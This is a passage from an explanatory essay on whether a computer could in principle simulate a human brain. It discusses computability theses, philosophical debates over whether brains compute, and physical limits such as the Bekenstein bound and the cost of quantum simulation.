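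The physicists Stephen Wolfram and David Deutsch both proposed broader principles in 1985. In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram wrote that one expects universal computers to be as powerful as any physically realisable system, and so able to simulate every physical system. He said this would hold if information in every physical system has a finite density and can travel only at a finite rate, in a space with a finite number of dimensions.

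These conditions would give a programmer what a simulation requires. If a cubic millimetre of brain contains only a finite amount of information, a finite list can record its complete state. If information travels at a limited speed, what happens in that cubic millimetre over the next microsecond depends only on its own state and that of the region around it, so the update rule can be local. Wolfram expected the principle to hold but did not prove it. He was mainly interested in its consequences, one of which is that simulating every step may often be the quickest way to find out what a system will do.

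In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed a principle of perfect simulation, limited to "finitely realizable" systems. A simulation is perfect in his sense if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish it from the original, even statistically. The simulating machine must also work "by finite means", which requires that at each step only a finite part of it moves, that this motion depends only on the state of a finite part, and that the rule for the motion can be stated in a finite form.

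Deutsch did not think an ordinary Turing machine could meet this standard in classical physics, because the states of a classical system form a continuum and a Turing machine has too few possible finite inputs to represent them all. He therefore stated his principle for a universal computer of any kind and proposed a quantum computer to meet the standard. He argued that it could perfectly simulate any real system whose quantum description needs only a finite number of dimensions. He wrote that the question of whether every finite system in nature is like that must remain open until physicists understand the universe better. His quantum computer computes exactly the same functions on whole numbers as a Turing machine, so it is not a hypercomputer.

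Deutsch called his principle empirical and compared it with the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, but a well-tested physical theory might contradict it. Such a theory might predict that a device could determine, within a fixed time, whether any given program would ever stop. The theory would be wrong if the device indicated that a program would run for ever and an ordinary computer then ran that program until it stopped. If the theory passed many tests of this and other kinds, there would be reason to doubt Deutsch's principle. He also thought that we can do arithmetic only because the laws of physics happen to allow machines and brains that add and multiply.

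The latest version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry combines the two proposals into what it calls the Deutsch–Wolfram thesis, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. Because the simulation need not be perfect, this version avoids Deutsch's objection about continuous states. It is close to what most people probably mean when they say that a computer could simulate a brain. The entry describes the thesis as an open question.

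### A valid version of the argument

The quick inference fails because it leaves out the physics. With the missing premises added, the argument looks like this:

1. The brain is a physical system, and physical laws govern its activity. (Empirical.)
2. Given the brain's starting state and its inputs, a Turing machine can compute what those laws imply for its activity, to any required precision. Where the laws involve chance, it can compute the probabilities. (Partly empirical and partly mathematical.)
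3. Some finite level of precision is enough for the chosen target, such as the full range of typical human behaviour. (Empirical, once someone has chosen the target.)
4. Therefore a large enough computer, with the right program and starting data, can simulate the brain well enough for that target.

The conclusion follows from the premises by logic and Turing's proof that a universal machine can compute anything that any Turing machine can compute. If the system being simulated involves chance, the computer also needs a source of random numbers good enough for the chosen precision.

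Premise 1 is weaker than physicalism about the mind. A person who believes that conscious experience is non-physical can still accept it, as long as they do not think that experience interferes with the neurons. But anyone who thinks a soul makes neurons fire in ways that physical laws do not predict must reject it. Neuroscientists could in principle find evidence of such interference, so this premise is empirical too.

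Most of the dispute should be about premise 2. Piccinini explains that scientists can simulate a system in this way if they know the equations that describe it and have numerical methods to approximate them. The simple neuron in the previous section met both conditions. But knowing the right equation is not always enough. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that the familiar equation for waves in three dimensions can lead from computable starting conditions to behaviour that no Turing machine can compute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature. The example shows that premise 2 is a substantive assumption, but it does not make the premise implausible for brains.

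If scientists had a paper-and-pencil procedure for working out a brain's next state to any precision, however long it took, the Church–Turing thesis would imply that a Turing machine could do the same work. But the thesis does not provide such a procedure or show that real brains behave as the procedure predicts.

Premise 3 is harder to satisfy for some of Sandberg and Bostrom's levels of success than for others. For example, matching every spike of one person's brain for a year might need extreme precision, because small errors can grow. Someone could therefore accept the argument for one level and reject it for another.

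"Large enough" in the conclusion sets no limit on memory or time. A stronger claim, called the extended Church–Turing thesis, concerns efficiency. In one version, if some device can compute a function in *T* steps, a Turing machine can compute it in *T* to the power of *k* steps, for some fixed *k*. If *k* were 2, a calculation that took the device a million steps would take the Turing machine at most a trillion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes this as another empirical hypothesis and reports a continuing debate about whether quantum computers refute it. The argument above does not depend on it, but a version of the argument limited to computers that could exist would need something like it.

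The argument also assumes that the right program and starting data are available, although critics such as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith doubt that anyone could obtain an adequate model of the brain. It does not assume that the brain is a computer. A process can be computable without being a computation, and the weather is probably an example. Many people think the argument needs the brain to be a computer, perhaps because the Churchlands' 1983 version started from the idea that what the mind-brain does is computable.

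## Whether the brain is a computer, and whether the claim needs it to be

People argue in two ways that a computer could simulate a brain. The physical argument, just given, starts from the laws that govern brain matter. It doesn't assume that the brain computes, just as astronomers can simulate the solar system without supposing that planets calculate their orbits. The computational argument starts from the idea that the brain works by computing, as a pocket calculator does. If the computation is what matters about the brain, a programmer can copy the computation and ignore the rest.

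### What each route offers

The computational route could allow a much coarser model. For example, one common circuit for adding two eight-bit numbers uses 28 transistors for each bit, or 224 in all. An engineer could simulate the circuit physically by tracking one voltage per transistor in steps of a trillionth of a second. If the circuit takes five billionths of a second to settle, the simulation needs 5,000 steps and more than a million voltage updates. An engineer who knows that the circuit adds can replace all this with a single addition.

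The shortcut gives the right answer only while the circuit works as an adder. It does not predict what happens when the chip overheats or the battery runs down. Similarly, a computational model of a brain might reproduce someone's conversation but would not predict how a fever, an anaesthetic or alcohol would change it, unless the programmer modelled those effects separately.

Physical models can be coarse too. Astronomers can treat the sun and the eight planets as nine points, each with three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, for 54 numbers in total. The Earth contains about 10 to the power of 50 atoms, but the details of individual atoms have almost no effect on its orbit. A coarse model of the brain could therefore work even if the brain does not compute, as long as scale separation holds.

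The computational route gives a reason to expect scale separation, because evolution might have made brains as tolerant of small variations in voltage as engineers make computers. It also suggests that a simulation should keep the details that carry the computation. Otherwise, researchers would have to find out by experiment how much detail is enough.

### Whether the computational argument is circular

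In a popular version of the computational argument, the premises are that the brain is a computer and that a universal machine can imitate any computer. The conclusion is that a universal machine can imitate the brain. Critics object that the first premise assumes the conclusion. Whether they are right depends on what "computer" means.

If "the brain is a computer" means that a Turing machine can reproduce the brain's behaviour, the critics are right that the argument is circular, because anyone who doubts that a computer can simulate the brain will doubt this premise for the same reasons. The premise might instead mean that the brain works by operating on signals that stand for things. The argument is then no longer circular, because recordings from nerve cells can support or undermine the premise. But it still needs the modest physical thesis to rule out the possibility that the brain is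 a hypercomputer.

The physical route avoids circularity if its premise rests on evidence about ions, membranes and molecules, because a sceptic can examine that evidence without first deciding whether simulation is possible. Asserting without such evidence that all physical processes are computable would assume the conclusion.

The fact that a computer can simulate the brain does not show that the brain is a computer, though some people argue that it does. Computers can also simulate the weather, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) lists rocks, rivers and ecosystems as other things that computers can model but that probably do not compute. Brette (2022), in *Brains as Computers*, makes the same point about nerve cells. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations from 1952, describes how electric currents across a cell's membrane change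 its voltage. A program can solve the equations by the Runge–Kutta method, which calculates the voltage in small time steps, but the voltage in a real cell does not change in this way.

### What makes a physical system a computer

The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave an early answer to the question of when a physical system performs a computation. On his view, now called the simple mapping account, a system performs a computation if we can match its physical states with the states of the computation, so that each physical change corresponds to a computational step.

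This condition is very easy to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun and a NOT gate, a circuit that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. If the gate's output becomes its next input, the gate produces 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock passes through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we label T and T+2 as "0" and T+1 and T+3 as "1", the rock also produces 0, 1, 0, 1. On the simple mapping account, the rock has performed the gate's computation.

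Putnam later argued that every physical system implements every computation in this way. Searle said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would also be running any program the brain runs.

If this were the right account of computation, the computational route would be useless. The brain would be performing every computation, including WordStar's, so a programmer trying to copy the brain's computation would not know which one to copy. The physical route would be unaffected, because it doesn't depend on what the brain computes.

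Chalmers and several other philosophers reply that the physical states must also cause one another in the right pattern. The rock's states do not, because the sun warms it from temperature T to T+1, and in the evening the same rock at T would cool down. Chalmers adds that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the physical system. A machine made of ten on–off switches, for example, has 1,024 possible overall states. The physical system would need ten matching parts, and it would have to move to the correct next state if put in any of the 1,024, including those it never enters. A wall could meet these conditions only by an extraordinary coincidence.

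Chalmers's conditions rule out the wall that runs WordStar, but they still imply that everything computes something. A rock, for example, implements a machine with only one state. In *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, Piccinini calls this result "limited pancomputationalism" and finds it preposterous that rocks, chairs and livers should compute in the same sense as digital computers. The result does little to weaken the computational route, which requires the brain to perform some particular, complicated computation and is compatible with rocks computing something too.

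Other accounts try to exclude rocks altogether. On the semantic account, only systems that process representations compute. In the version Maley defends, a device computes when a mechanism manipulates representations and responds only to the physical properties that represent something. A digital computer might store the number 86 as 01010110, with five volts for each 1 and zero volts for each 0. An analog computer might store it as 86 volts in a single component. Changing these voltages in the right way is computation, but heating the components with a hair dryer is not, because their temperature doesn't represent the number.

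Piccinini thinks a system can compute without representing anything. On his mechanistic account, a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to turn inputs into outputs according to a rule. The rule must depend only on differences between parts of the inputs, not on what the inputs are made of. A calculator meets this condition because the rule for addition works equally well with voltages, gears or marbles. A stomach isn't a computing system, because its function is to digest food, which depends on the food's chemistry.

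Piccinini believes that brains compute in this general sense, since the effects of spikes depend largely on their rate and timing, which other materials could carry as well. But he argues that neural computation may be neither digital nor analog. A digital computer works on strings of separate symbols, and neuroscientists have found no general way to divide a neuron's spikes into symbols. An analog computer works on continuously varying quantities, whereas a spike either happens or does not. If neural computation is a third kind, the mathematics of Turing machines does not automatically apply to it, and someone who accepts that the brain computes would still need a separate argument that a Turing machine can reproduce the results.

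Knowing that a brain computes would also not reveal which computation it performs. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, contrast computers people build with natural ones such as brains, insect colonies and single cells. The designer of a built computer decides in advance which physical states stand for which values. For a natural one, scientists have to work out this code or impose one, and Wolpert and Korbel show that many systems allow infinitely many codes.

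Their proof uses a universal machine, whose input is a program and some data. Suppose that the starting and finishing states of a natural system match the inputs and outputs of such a machine. An observer who considers only the starting states that contain a doubling program will find that the system doubles numbers, while one who considers only those that contain a squaring program will find that it squares them. So a programmer who takes the computational route has to discover the brain's code as well as its wiring, and needs a reason to prefer one code to another.

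### Positions on the brain

Computationalists believe that the brain computes, and usually also that the same computation could run on a different material. *Does neural computation feel like something?* lists sound localization, navigation, depth perception and language processing among the brain's computations. Maley's example is a moth escaping from a bat. As the bat's calls get louder, neurons connected to the moth's ear spike more often. The moth steers away from the sound when it is quiet, and makes sudden erratic movements, such as closing its wings completely, when it is loud. The spike rate represents how near the bat is, and other neurons use that rate to select a manoeuvre. Maley concludes that the moth's nervous system literally computes, probably in analog form. This could turn out to be false, for instance if the spikes were not really representations. Maley also accepts that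 neurons do many things besides compute.

Some computationalists avoid the word "computer". *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm* compares the brain to a mechanical adder, which follows the procedure for binary addition even though it makes no sense to ask which part is hardware and which is software. The MIT Press Reader's *Is Life a Form of Computation?* argues that randomness and parallel processing are no reason to deny that living things compute, because modern computing relies on both.

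Searle accepts that a computer can simulate the brain but denies that anyone could discover that the brain is a digital computer. He grants that a stricter definition would probably stop walls from running WordStar, but he sees a deeper problem. He thinks a physical event is a symbol only if someone treats it as one, just as a naturally formed object is a chair only if someone uses it as one. The user of a desktop computer supplies the interpretation. Nobody does this for the brain, unless a little person inside it reads the signals. Searle therefore considers "the brain is a digital computer" too unclear even to be false. He also notes that a word processor simulates a typewriter, yet nobody concludes that typewriters run word-processing software.

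*The Projective Consciousness Model and Phenomenal Selfhood* takes the opposite view, that the brain's causal organisation allows it to implement computations regardless of what any observer thinks. Searle allows, however, that we could find a pattern of events in a brain with the same structure as a running program, and that anyone who knew the pattern could predict later stages from earlier ones. A simulation has to make exactly these predictions, so a coarse model based on the pattern could succeed even if Searle is right that the pattern is not a computation.

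The philosopher Tim van Gelder questioned computationalism in 1995 with an example from steam engines. *What else could it be?* (2010) explains that he compared a computational and a dynamical way to keep an engine running at a constant speed. A computational device would repeatedly measure the speed, compare it with the target, calculate how far to move the steam valve, and move it. James Watt's centrifugal governor does the job without this sequence of steps. The engine turns a spindle that carries two hinged arms, each with a metal ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outward and a linkage closes the valve. When it slows down, the balls drop and the valve opens.

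One equation describes how the angle of the arms, *θ*, changes:

θ″ = ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r θ′.

Here *ω* is the speed of the spindle, *l* is the length of the arms, *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *r* measures friction. The rate at which the angle changes is θ′, and the rate at which θ′ changes is θ″. With arms half a metre long, the angle settles at about 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second, and at about 57 degrees when it turns at 6. The angle and the engine speed continuously affect each other. Van Gelder thinks cognition works more like this than like a series of calculations. The neuroscientist Scott Kelso found a possible example in people who wagged their two index fingers in opposite phase. Above a certain speed, they could only move the fingers in step, and an equation for the difference in phase between the fingers predicts this switch.

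Van Gelder argues against computationalism, not against simulation. A programmer can step the governor's equation forward by the same method as the windmill's, and Kelso's equation is just as easy to simulate. Philosophers can also dispute van Gelder's claim that the governor works without computing. If the arms' angle represents the engine's speed, the governor might count as a simple analog computer by Maley's criteria, but van Gelder denies that the angle is a representation.

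Brette's main objection is that computers are programmable and brains are not. Evolution does not program brains, because natural selection acts on random changes and has no goal. Learning is not programming either, since it follows its own rules, and a cat cannot reprogram itself to play chess. In the 2026 book *The Brain, In Theory*, Brette adds that many network models treat connection strengths as settings the modeller can choose freely, like a program, whereas in a real brain those strengths change along with everything else.

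This is useful advice for anyone simulating a brain, because the simulation's state has to include the connection strengths and the simulation needs a rule for how they change. It does not show that such a simulation is impossible, and Brette accepts that an algorithm can simulate the Hodgkin–Huxley model. In reply to the main objection, Maley argues that analog computers need not be programmable in Brette's sense to be computers.

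Richards and Lillicrap (2022) consider the dispute over whether the brain is a computer a matter of definitions. They say that computer scientists use "computer" for any physical machinery that could in theory compute every computable function. Brains qualify because a person with a pencil, enough paper and enough time could carry out any program. Outside computer science, people usually mean a manufactured device that processes its inputs one step at a time, which a brain is not. They accept that computers can simulate aspects of neural circuits but consider this irrelevant to whether the brain is a computer.

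Brette answers that a pile of transistors could also compute any computable function if someone wired it up correctly, but nobody calls the pile a computer. The pencil-and-paper argument supports neither route, because working through a computation on paper, as in long division, does not show what the person's neurons are doing. Richards and Lillicrap are probably right that much of the quarrel is about the word "computer". But whether a model that keeps only the spikes would predict a person's behaviour is a factual question that no definition of the word can answer.

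### A computation tied to its material

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru agree with computationalists that the brain computes, but they deny that anyone can separate the computation from the material that carries it out. In their 2025 paper, quoted in Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru’s Biological Computationalism*, they write that in the brain "the substrate is the algorithm". Their summary, Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026), lists three defining properties of biological computation.

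- It is hybrid: discrete events such as spikes interact with continuous processes such as changing voltages and drifting chemicals.
- It is scale-inseparable: ion channels, cells, circuits and the whole brain affect one another, with no clean boundary between an algorithm and the hardware that runs it.
- It is metabolically grounded: the need to save energy shapes how the brain represents things and learns.

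Some of the biology behind this is well established. In the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, Milinkovic points out that some neurons do not spike but signal with continuously varying voltages, which can carry more information per second than spikes. Neurons also influence their neighbours through electric fields, without any synapse. A model of only spikes and synapses would leave out both effects.

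Milinkovic also describes experiments on how strongly large-scale brain activity depends on smaller-scale activity. The dependence was greater when people were awake than in deep sleep or under the anaesthetics propofol and xenon, although ketamine sometimes preserved or increased it. If the result is right, coarse models may be least reliable for the waking brain, the one most people would want to simulate. But the measurements show only that the scales depend on each other to some degree, not how much detail a model would need to predict what a person does.

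Milinkovic and Aru focus mainly on consciousness and do not claim that only living tissue could have it. Their position on simulation is less clear. In the talk, Milinkovic says that digital systems only approximate the brain's continuity, that biological computation may not be equivalent to Turing computation, and that its multi-scale character is not "something that can be simulated". Yet Milinkovic's research involves building computer models of the whole brain.

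The claim that a computer could simulate a brain requires only a chosen degree of accuracy, so approximation is compatible with it. The remark about Turing's kind of computation could mean that the brain is organised differently from a digital computer, which is true and compatible with simulation. It would rule out simulation only if neurons did something that no Turing machine could calculate closely enough, and Milinkovic and Aru give no example of this. They point out that a dendrite, a branch that receives a neuron's inputs, responds to the order and timing of earlier signals as well as to the latest one. A programmer can handle this by adding the recent signals, or the chemical traces they leave, to the simulated state. Similarly, if several scales affect one another, the update rule can calculate them together.

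*From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* distinguishes a simulation, which shares only a mathematical structure with the brain, from a duplicate, which has the same relevant measurable properties and causal processes. Milinkovic and Aru's conditions for a conscious machine are closer to conditions for a duplicate. If they are right about how the brain works, a programmer who wants only to reproduce its activity could not take the computational route's shortcut. The programmer could still take the physical route, but the model would have to include continuous voltages, electric fields, chemistry and perhaps the cells' energy supply.

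## What known physics implies about simulating the matter of a brain

People who say that no known physical barrier prevents a computer from simulating a brain usually rely on three results. Experimenters have tested the relevant laws thoroughly, a brain-sized object can probably hold only a finite amount of information, and a computer can calculate how a quantum system changes to any desired accuracy. These results depend on assumptions, and the quantum calculation is far beyond the capacity of any ordinary computer unless the programmer leaves out most of the detail.

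### The laws at the energies found in a brain

The Standard Model is physicists' best-tested account of matter, and it covers the known particles and every known force except gravity. The physicist Frank Wilczek calls the combination of the Standard Model and Einstein's theory of gravity the "Core Theory". According to *Physics in 100 Years* (2015), experiments have tested the Core Theory's equations far more accurately, and under far more extreme conditions, than chemistry or biology requires.

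Carroll (2021), in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*, argues that we already know the laws of physics underlying everyday life, brains included. His argument relies on the Core Theory being an effective field theory, which describes what happens below a certain energy whatever happens above it. Astronomers who tested Newton's law of gravity on the planets couldn't tell where it would stop working. It fails where gravity is strong, but it might have failed at high speeds or for antimatter. With an effective field theory, physicists know in advance that any failure should appear at high energies. If the theory passes its tests up to some energy, they have reason to trust it below that energy, even in situations nobody has tested.

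Physicists have tested the Core Theory at energies far above those involved in brain chemistry. They measure particle energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery. Breaking the bond between two carbon atoms takes 3.6 eV, and pulling the electron out of a hydrogen atom takes 13.6 eV. Carroll sets a generous limit for everyday life of 10^9 eV per particle, high enough to include the nuclear reactions that power the Sun. Colliders have tested the theory up to about 10^11 eV, roughly ten billion times the energies of brain chemistry.

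An undiscovered particle could affect neurons only if it interacted with ordinary matter, and quantum field theory implies that colliders can create any particle that does, given enough energy. Physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, looked for signs of such particles in the decay of a heavy particle called the Z. Their measurements correspond to 2.984 ± 0.008 kinds of neutrino. Physicists already know of three kinds, so the result rules out another particle lighter than about 4 × 10^10 eV that interacts as strongly as a neutrino. Even neutrinos rarely interact with matter. About 10^21 pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one interacts with an atom in the body.

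Colliders could have missed a heavier particle, but it would have to be rare, because astronomers know roughly how much unseen matter there is. If each such particle had a mass of 10^11 eV, a litre of brain could contain only about three of them at a time.

Experiments also tightly limit how strong an unknown force could be. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between two neurons. At a micrometre, a tenth of the width of a small cell, a new force could be a billion times stronger than gravity and still be only 10^-27 times as strong as electromagnetism.

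Everyday objects consist of electrons and about 254 kinds of stable atomic nuclei, which interact through electromagnetism and gravity. To simulate the matter of a brain, a programmer needs only these ingredients and the rules they follow. Carroll does not claim that this physics explains how brains work, and says that understanding particles helps little with psychology.

### What could upset the argument

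Carroll assumes that the world is entirely physical and that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold at everyday energies. Locality means, roughly, that things affect only their immediate surroundings. Physicists have tested these principles very precisely, but no one has rigorously proved that they lead to an effective field theory at low energies. The physicist Steven Weinberg called this claim a "folk theorem".

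Carroll lists some ways the argument could fail. Minds might not be physical. Quantum events that look random might follow a hidden pattern, which some theorists have explored in connection with consciousness. Or a force might depend on how particles are arranged, so that electrons, protons and neutrons produce it when they form a human brain but not when they form a cantaloupe. As far as Carroll knows, nobody has investigated this last possibility carefully, and he sees little reason to.

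Physicists have run almost all their precise experiments on inanimate matter. Page (2020), in *Possible Superluminal Propagation inside Conscious Beings*, points out that we therefore have "virtually no direct evidence" on whether the Core Theory fully describes conscious beings. He considers a speculative theory in which conscious experience corresponds to quantum properties spread over many atoms at once. If those properties also affected the atoms, signals might cross the conscious part of a brain faster than light, arriving between 10 attoseconds (10^-17 seconds) and 300 picoseconds early. One conceivable test would be to send X-rays through that region and check whether any came out too soon. Page thinks the effect probably does not exist, and doubts that anyone will be able to test for it soon.

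Page is right that there is no direct evidence, but the indirect evidence is strong. Brains consist of the same kinds of atoms as everything else, and a law that changed when those atoms formed a brain would be unlike any known physical law. Even such a law would allow simulation if it were Turing-computable. Page's effect, for example, would only add a term to the equation that determines how the quantum state changes.

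### A ceiling on the information in a brain

Knowing the laws of physics would not be enough to simulate a brain if a complete description of it were infinitely long. Wolfram's version of the physical thesis required information to have a finite density. The best-known argument that it does comes from black hole physics.

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed in 1981 that an object of a given size and energy can have only so much entropy. Entropy here measures how many microscopic states the object could be in. The base-2 logarithm of that number gives the information in bits, just as in Turing's measure of storage capacity. Bekenstein imagined dropping the object into a black hole. Its entropy would vanish from view, while the black hole's own entropy would rise by an amount that depends on the energy it swallowed. If a small, light object could hold unlimited entropy, the total would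 fall, contrary to the second law of thermodynamics. As Bekenstein explains in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, an object of total energy *E* that fits inside a sphere of radius *R* must therefore satisfy

S ≤ 2πER / ħc,

where *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.055 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 converts the result to bits. *E* includes the energy of the object's mass, *mc²*, so the limit for a mass *m* is

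I ≤ 2πmcR / (ħ ln 2).

For a brain, we can take a slightly generous mass of 1.5 kg and a radius of 6.7 cm, which gives a sphere of about 1.26 litres:

I ≤ 2π × 1.5 × (3.00 × 10^8) × 0.067 / (1.055 × 10^-34 × 0.693) ≈ 2.6 × 10^42 bits.

Strictly, the bound applies to complete, isolated objects, but a brain exchanges blood, heat and nerve signals with the body. Using a larger sphere that encloses the whole body raises the limit, but it remains finite. A 70 kg person inside a sphere with a radius of one metre could hold at most 1.8 × 10^45 bits.

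These figures are upper limits, so we can learn almost nothing from them about what a brain stores. *Quantum Information and Quantum Black Holes* explains that the bound counts states at the deepest level of structure, whether or not any technology could use them. The bound also counts the energy in the mass of atomic nuclei, nearly all of which plays no part in how neurons work. Ordinary matter cannot get near the limit because its particles move slowly. Bekenstein's formula for slow particles implies that the bound is at least 1.8 billion times the entropy of an object containing 10^26 identical ones.

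*Ultimate physical limits to computation* describes an imaginary "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which uses all its energy and memory space for computing. It would hold about 10^31 bits and would look like matter at a billion degrees. A brain is much colder and consists mostly of water, so the entropy of water is a better guide to how much microscopic detail it contains.

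| What the figure measures | Bits |
|---|---|
| Bekenstein's ceiling for 1.5 kg within 6.7 cm | 2.6 × 10^42 |
| The "ultimate laptop" | about 10^31 |
| Entropy of 1.5 kg of water at room temperature | about 6 × 10^26 |
| One bit for each of 100 trillion synapses | 10^14 |

Physicists disagree about how much the Bekenstein bound establishes. Hayden and Wang (2023), in *What exactly does Bekenstein bound?*, write that its use as a general limit on information "remains folklore rather than established fact". Horacio Casini has proved a precise version, but it concerns how well measurements within a region can distinguish matter from empty space. Hayden and Wang tested the general limit on a model in which a stationary sender transmits messages to an accelerating receiver. The bound held for ordinary bits and quantum bits. It failed for "zero-bits", a resource that can replace quantum bits in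 some tasks, when only the receiver's position and energy were limited, but it held when the same kind of limits also applied to the sender.

*Indeterministic finite-precision physics and intuitionistic mathematics* (2021) raises another objection, that people link entropy with information "too readily". On this view, entropy belongs to our description of a system, not the system itself, so a limit on entropy does not show that the underlying quantities have finitely many digits.

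The case for finite information does not depend entirely on black holes. In ordinary quantum mechanics, a fixed number of particles confined to a box, with a limit on their total energy, have only finitely many states that a measurement could reliably tell apart. If a brain and its inputs also have finitely many distinguishable states, and we accept a small error, then a finite table could list what each state leads to over the next moment, or the probability of each outcome. A Turing machine can follow any finite table, so it could simulate the brain to within that error. This argument shows only that a suitable table exists. The table could have up to 2 to the power of 2.6 × 10^42 rows, which is too many for anyone to write out.

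### Calculating quantum change in small steps

The laws of quantum mechanics provide a much shorter rule than the table. For example, a proton's spin can point up or down, and its quantum state consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for "up" and one for "down". Squaring the size of an amplitude gives the probability of finding the spin in that state. The Schrödinger equation determines how the amplitudes change, based on the Hamiltonian, a mathematical description of the energies and interactions in the system.

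In *Universal Quantum Simulators*, Lloyd (1996) describes a way to calculate these changes in short steps. If the Hamiltonian is a sum of simple parts, *H* = *H*₁ + *H*₂ + …, the program applies each part in turn for a short time, then repeats the cycle. Lloyd compares this to parking in a tight space, where a driver who cannot move the car directly sideways shifts it over by going forward and back many times.

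For example, suppose two influences act on a particle that starts in the "up" state. One turns "up" into "down" and back, and the other changes the relative phase of the two amplitudes without changing either probability. (In physicists' notation, *H* = *X* + *Z*.) The influences act at the same time for one unit of time, but the program applies them in turn, starting with the phase change.

| Number of cycles | Calculated chance of finding the particle "down" |
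|---|---|
| 1 | 70.8% |
| 2 | 54.5% |
| 4 | 50.2% |
| 8 | 49.1% |
| Exact answer | 48.8% |

With enough cycles, the result can be made arbitrarily close to the exact answer. Lloyd shows that this is also true for larger systems. The number of cycles needed grows in proportion to *t*²/*ε*, where *t* is the simulated time and *ε* is the permitted error, so simulating twice as much time to the same accuracy takes four times as many cycles.

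In *Simulating Physics with Computers* (1982), the physicist Richard Feynman asked whether a computer could do "exactly the same as nature". He noted that this would require a finite number of logical operations to capture everything that happens in a finite volume of space and time. Existing physics does not meet that condition, because it treats space as continuous, down to infinitely small distances. Feynman concluded that if exact simulation is possible, the present laws must be wrong. The claim that a brain can be simulated requires only a chosen degree of accuracy, so a programmer can replace continuous space with a fine grid even if real space has no grid.

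### The cost on an ordinary computer

Storing the quantum state is much harder than updating it. Two particles with two states each have four possible arrangements: up–up, up–down, down–up and down–down. Their joint quantum state can combine all four, so describing it takes four amplitudes. A third particle doubles this to eight, and *n* particles require 2^n amplitudes.

| Two-state particles | Amplitudes to store | Memory, at 16 bytes each |
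|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 40 | about 10^12 | 18 terabytes |
| 50 | about 10^15 | 18 petabytes |
| 300 | about 2 × 10^90 | More numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe (about 10^80) |

This growth is compatible with Bekenstein's bound, because fifty such particles have 2^50 distinguishable states, which is only 50 bits of information. But a general quantum state is a combination of all those states, and an ordinary computer has to store an amplitude for each one.

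A brain-sized mass of water contains about 1.5 × 10^26 atoms. Even if each atom had only two states, which is a drastic simplification, the number of amplitudes needed to describe their joint quantum state would have more than 10^25 digits. Lloyd calculated in *Computational capacity of the universe* that the universe can have performed at most 10^120 operations on 10^90 bits since it began. A programmer can save memory by adding up the contributions of all possible histories one at a time, without storing the full list of amplitudes. But the number of histories also grows exponentially with the number of atoms, so the calculation would take too long.

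Classical systems that involve chance pose a similar problem, but Feynman found a way round it. Calculating the probability of every possible arrangement of many particles diffusing through a grid would take an exponentially large computer. A computer with a source of random numbers can instead follow one possible history, moving each particle at random with the right probabilities. Over many runs, each outcome appears about as often as it does in nature. This method does not work for quantum systems in general, because amplitudes can be negative as well as positive, so different histories can cancel each other out.

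Ordinary computers can still answer some questions about large quantum systems. Lloyd mentions random-sampling methods that estimate properties of a system's lowest-energy state in a manageable time, though they typically work only for a restricted class of quantum states. Nobody has found an efficient general method or proved that one is impossible.

### What a quantum computer would change

Feynman suggested building the computer itself out of quantum parts. Fifty two-state parts can take on a combination of 2^50 arrangements without anyone having to write down the amplitudes. Lloyd later proved that this works for a large class of systems, with a number of quantum bits proportional to the number of particles. The proof has conditions:

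- Each part of the Hamiltonian must involve only a few particles at a time, and the number of parts must not grow too quickly with the size of the system. Electric forces between pairs of particles satisfy this.
- Each elementary operation must be accurate enough to keep the total error within the permitted limit.
- Someone must be able to prepare the starting state and read out the result in a reasonable number of steps.
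- If the system exchanges energy with its surroundings, as a brain does, the effects of those surroundings must fade over a limited time and distance.

The efficient method requires this condition on the Hamiltonian. For an arbitrary quantum process, a quantum computer needs about as many operations as an ordinary computer, though much less memory. If, as Page speculated, some term in the Hamiltonian linked a thousand molecules at once, the efficient method might fail for brains.

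Measuring a quantum computer at the end of a simulation gives one outcome, with the right probability, rather than the full list of amplitudes. That is enough to follow one thing a brain might have done, which is all that Sandberg and Bostrom's looser standard requires.

A quantum simulation of every atom in a brain would need well over 10^26 quantum bits. If each bit were a single atom, the bits might weigh a few kilograms, not counting the equipment to control them. No one knows how to build such a machine, but unlike an ordinary computer running the same simulation, it would not need more matter than the universe contains.

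With unlimited memory and time, an ordinary computer could also run the full quantum simulation, because every step is finite arithmetic to a chosen accuracy. Known physics therefore supports the claim that a computer can simulate a brain "in principle", in Deutsch's sense. But no ordinary computer that fits inside the universe could run the full simulation by any known method. Expecting a real computer of this kind to simulate a brain means assuming that nearly all of the quantum detail can be left out. There are good reasons to expect this, including that contact with warm surroundings quickly destroys most large quantum superpositions, but neither the Core Theory nor the Bekenstein bound guarantees it.

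### How much a missing barrier proves

A sceptic can reply that failing to find a barrier does not show there is none. In 1928 the mathematicians David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a general method of testing logical formulas. Nobody knew of any barrier to such a method at the time, but Turing later proved it impossible.

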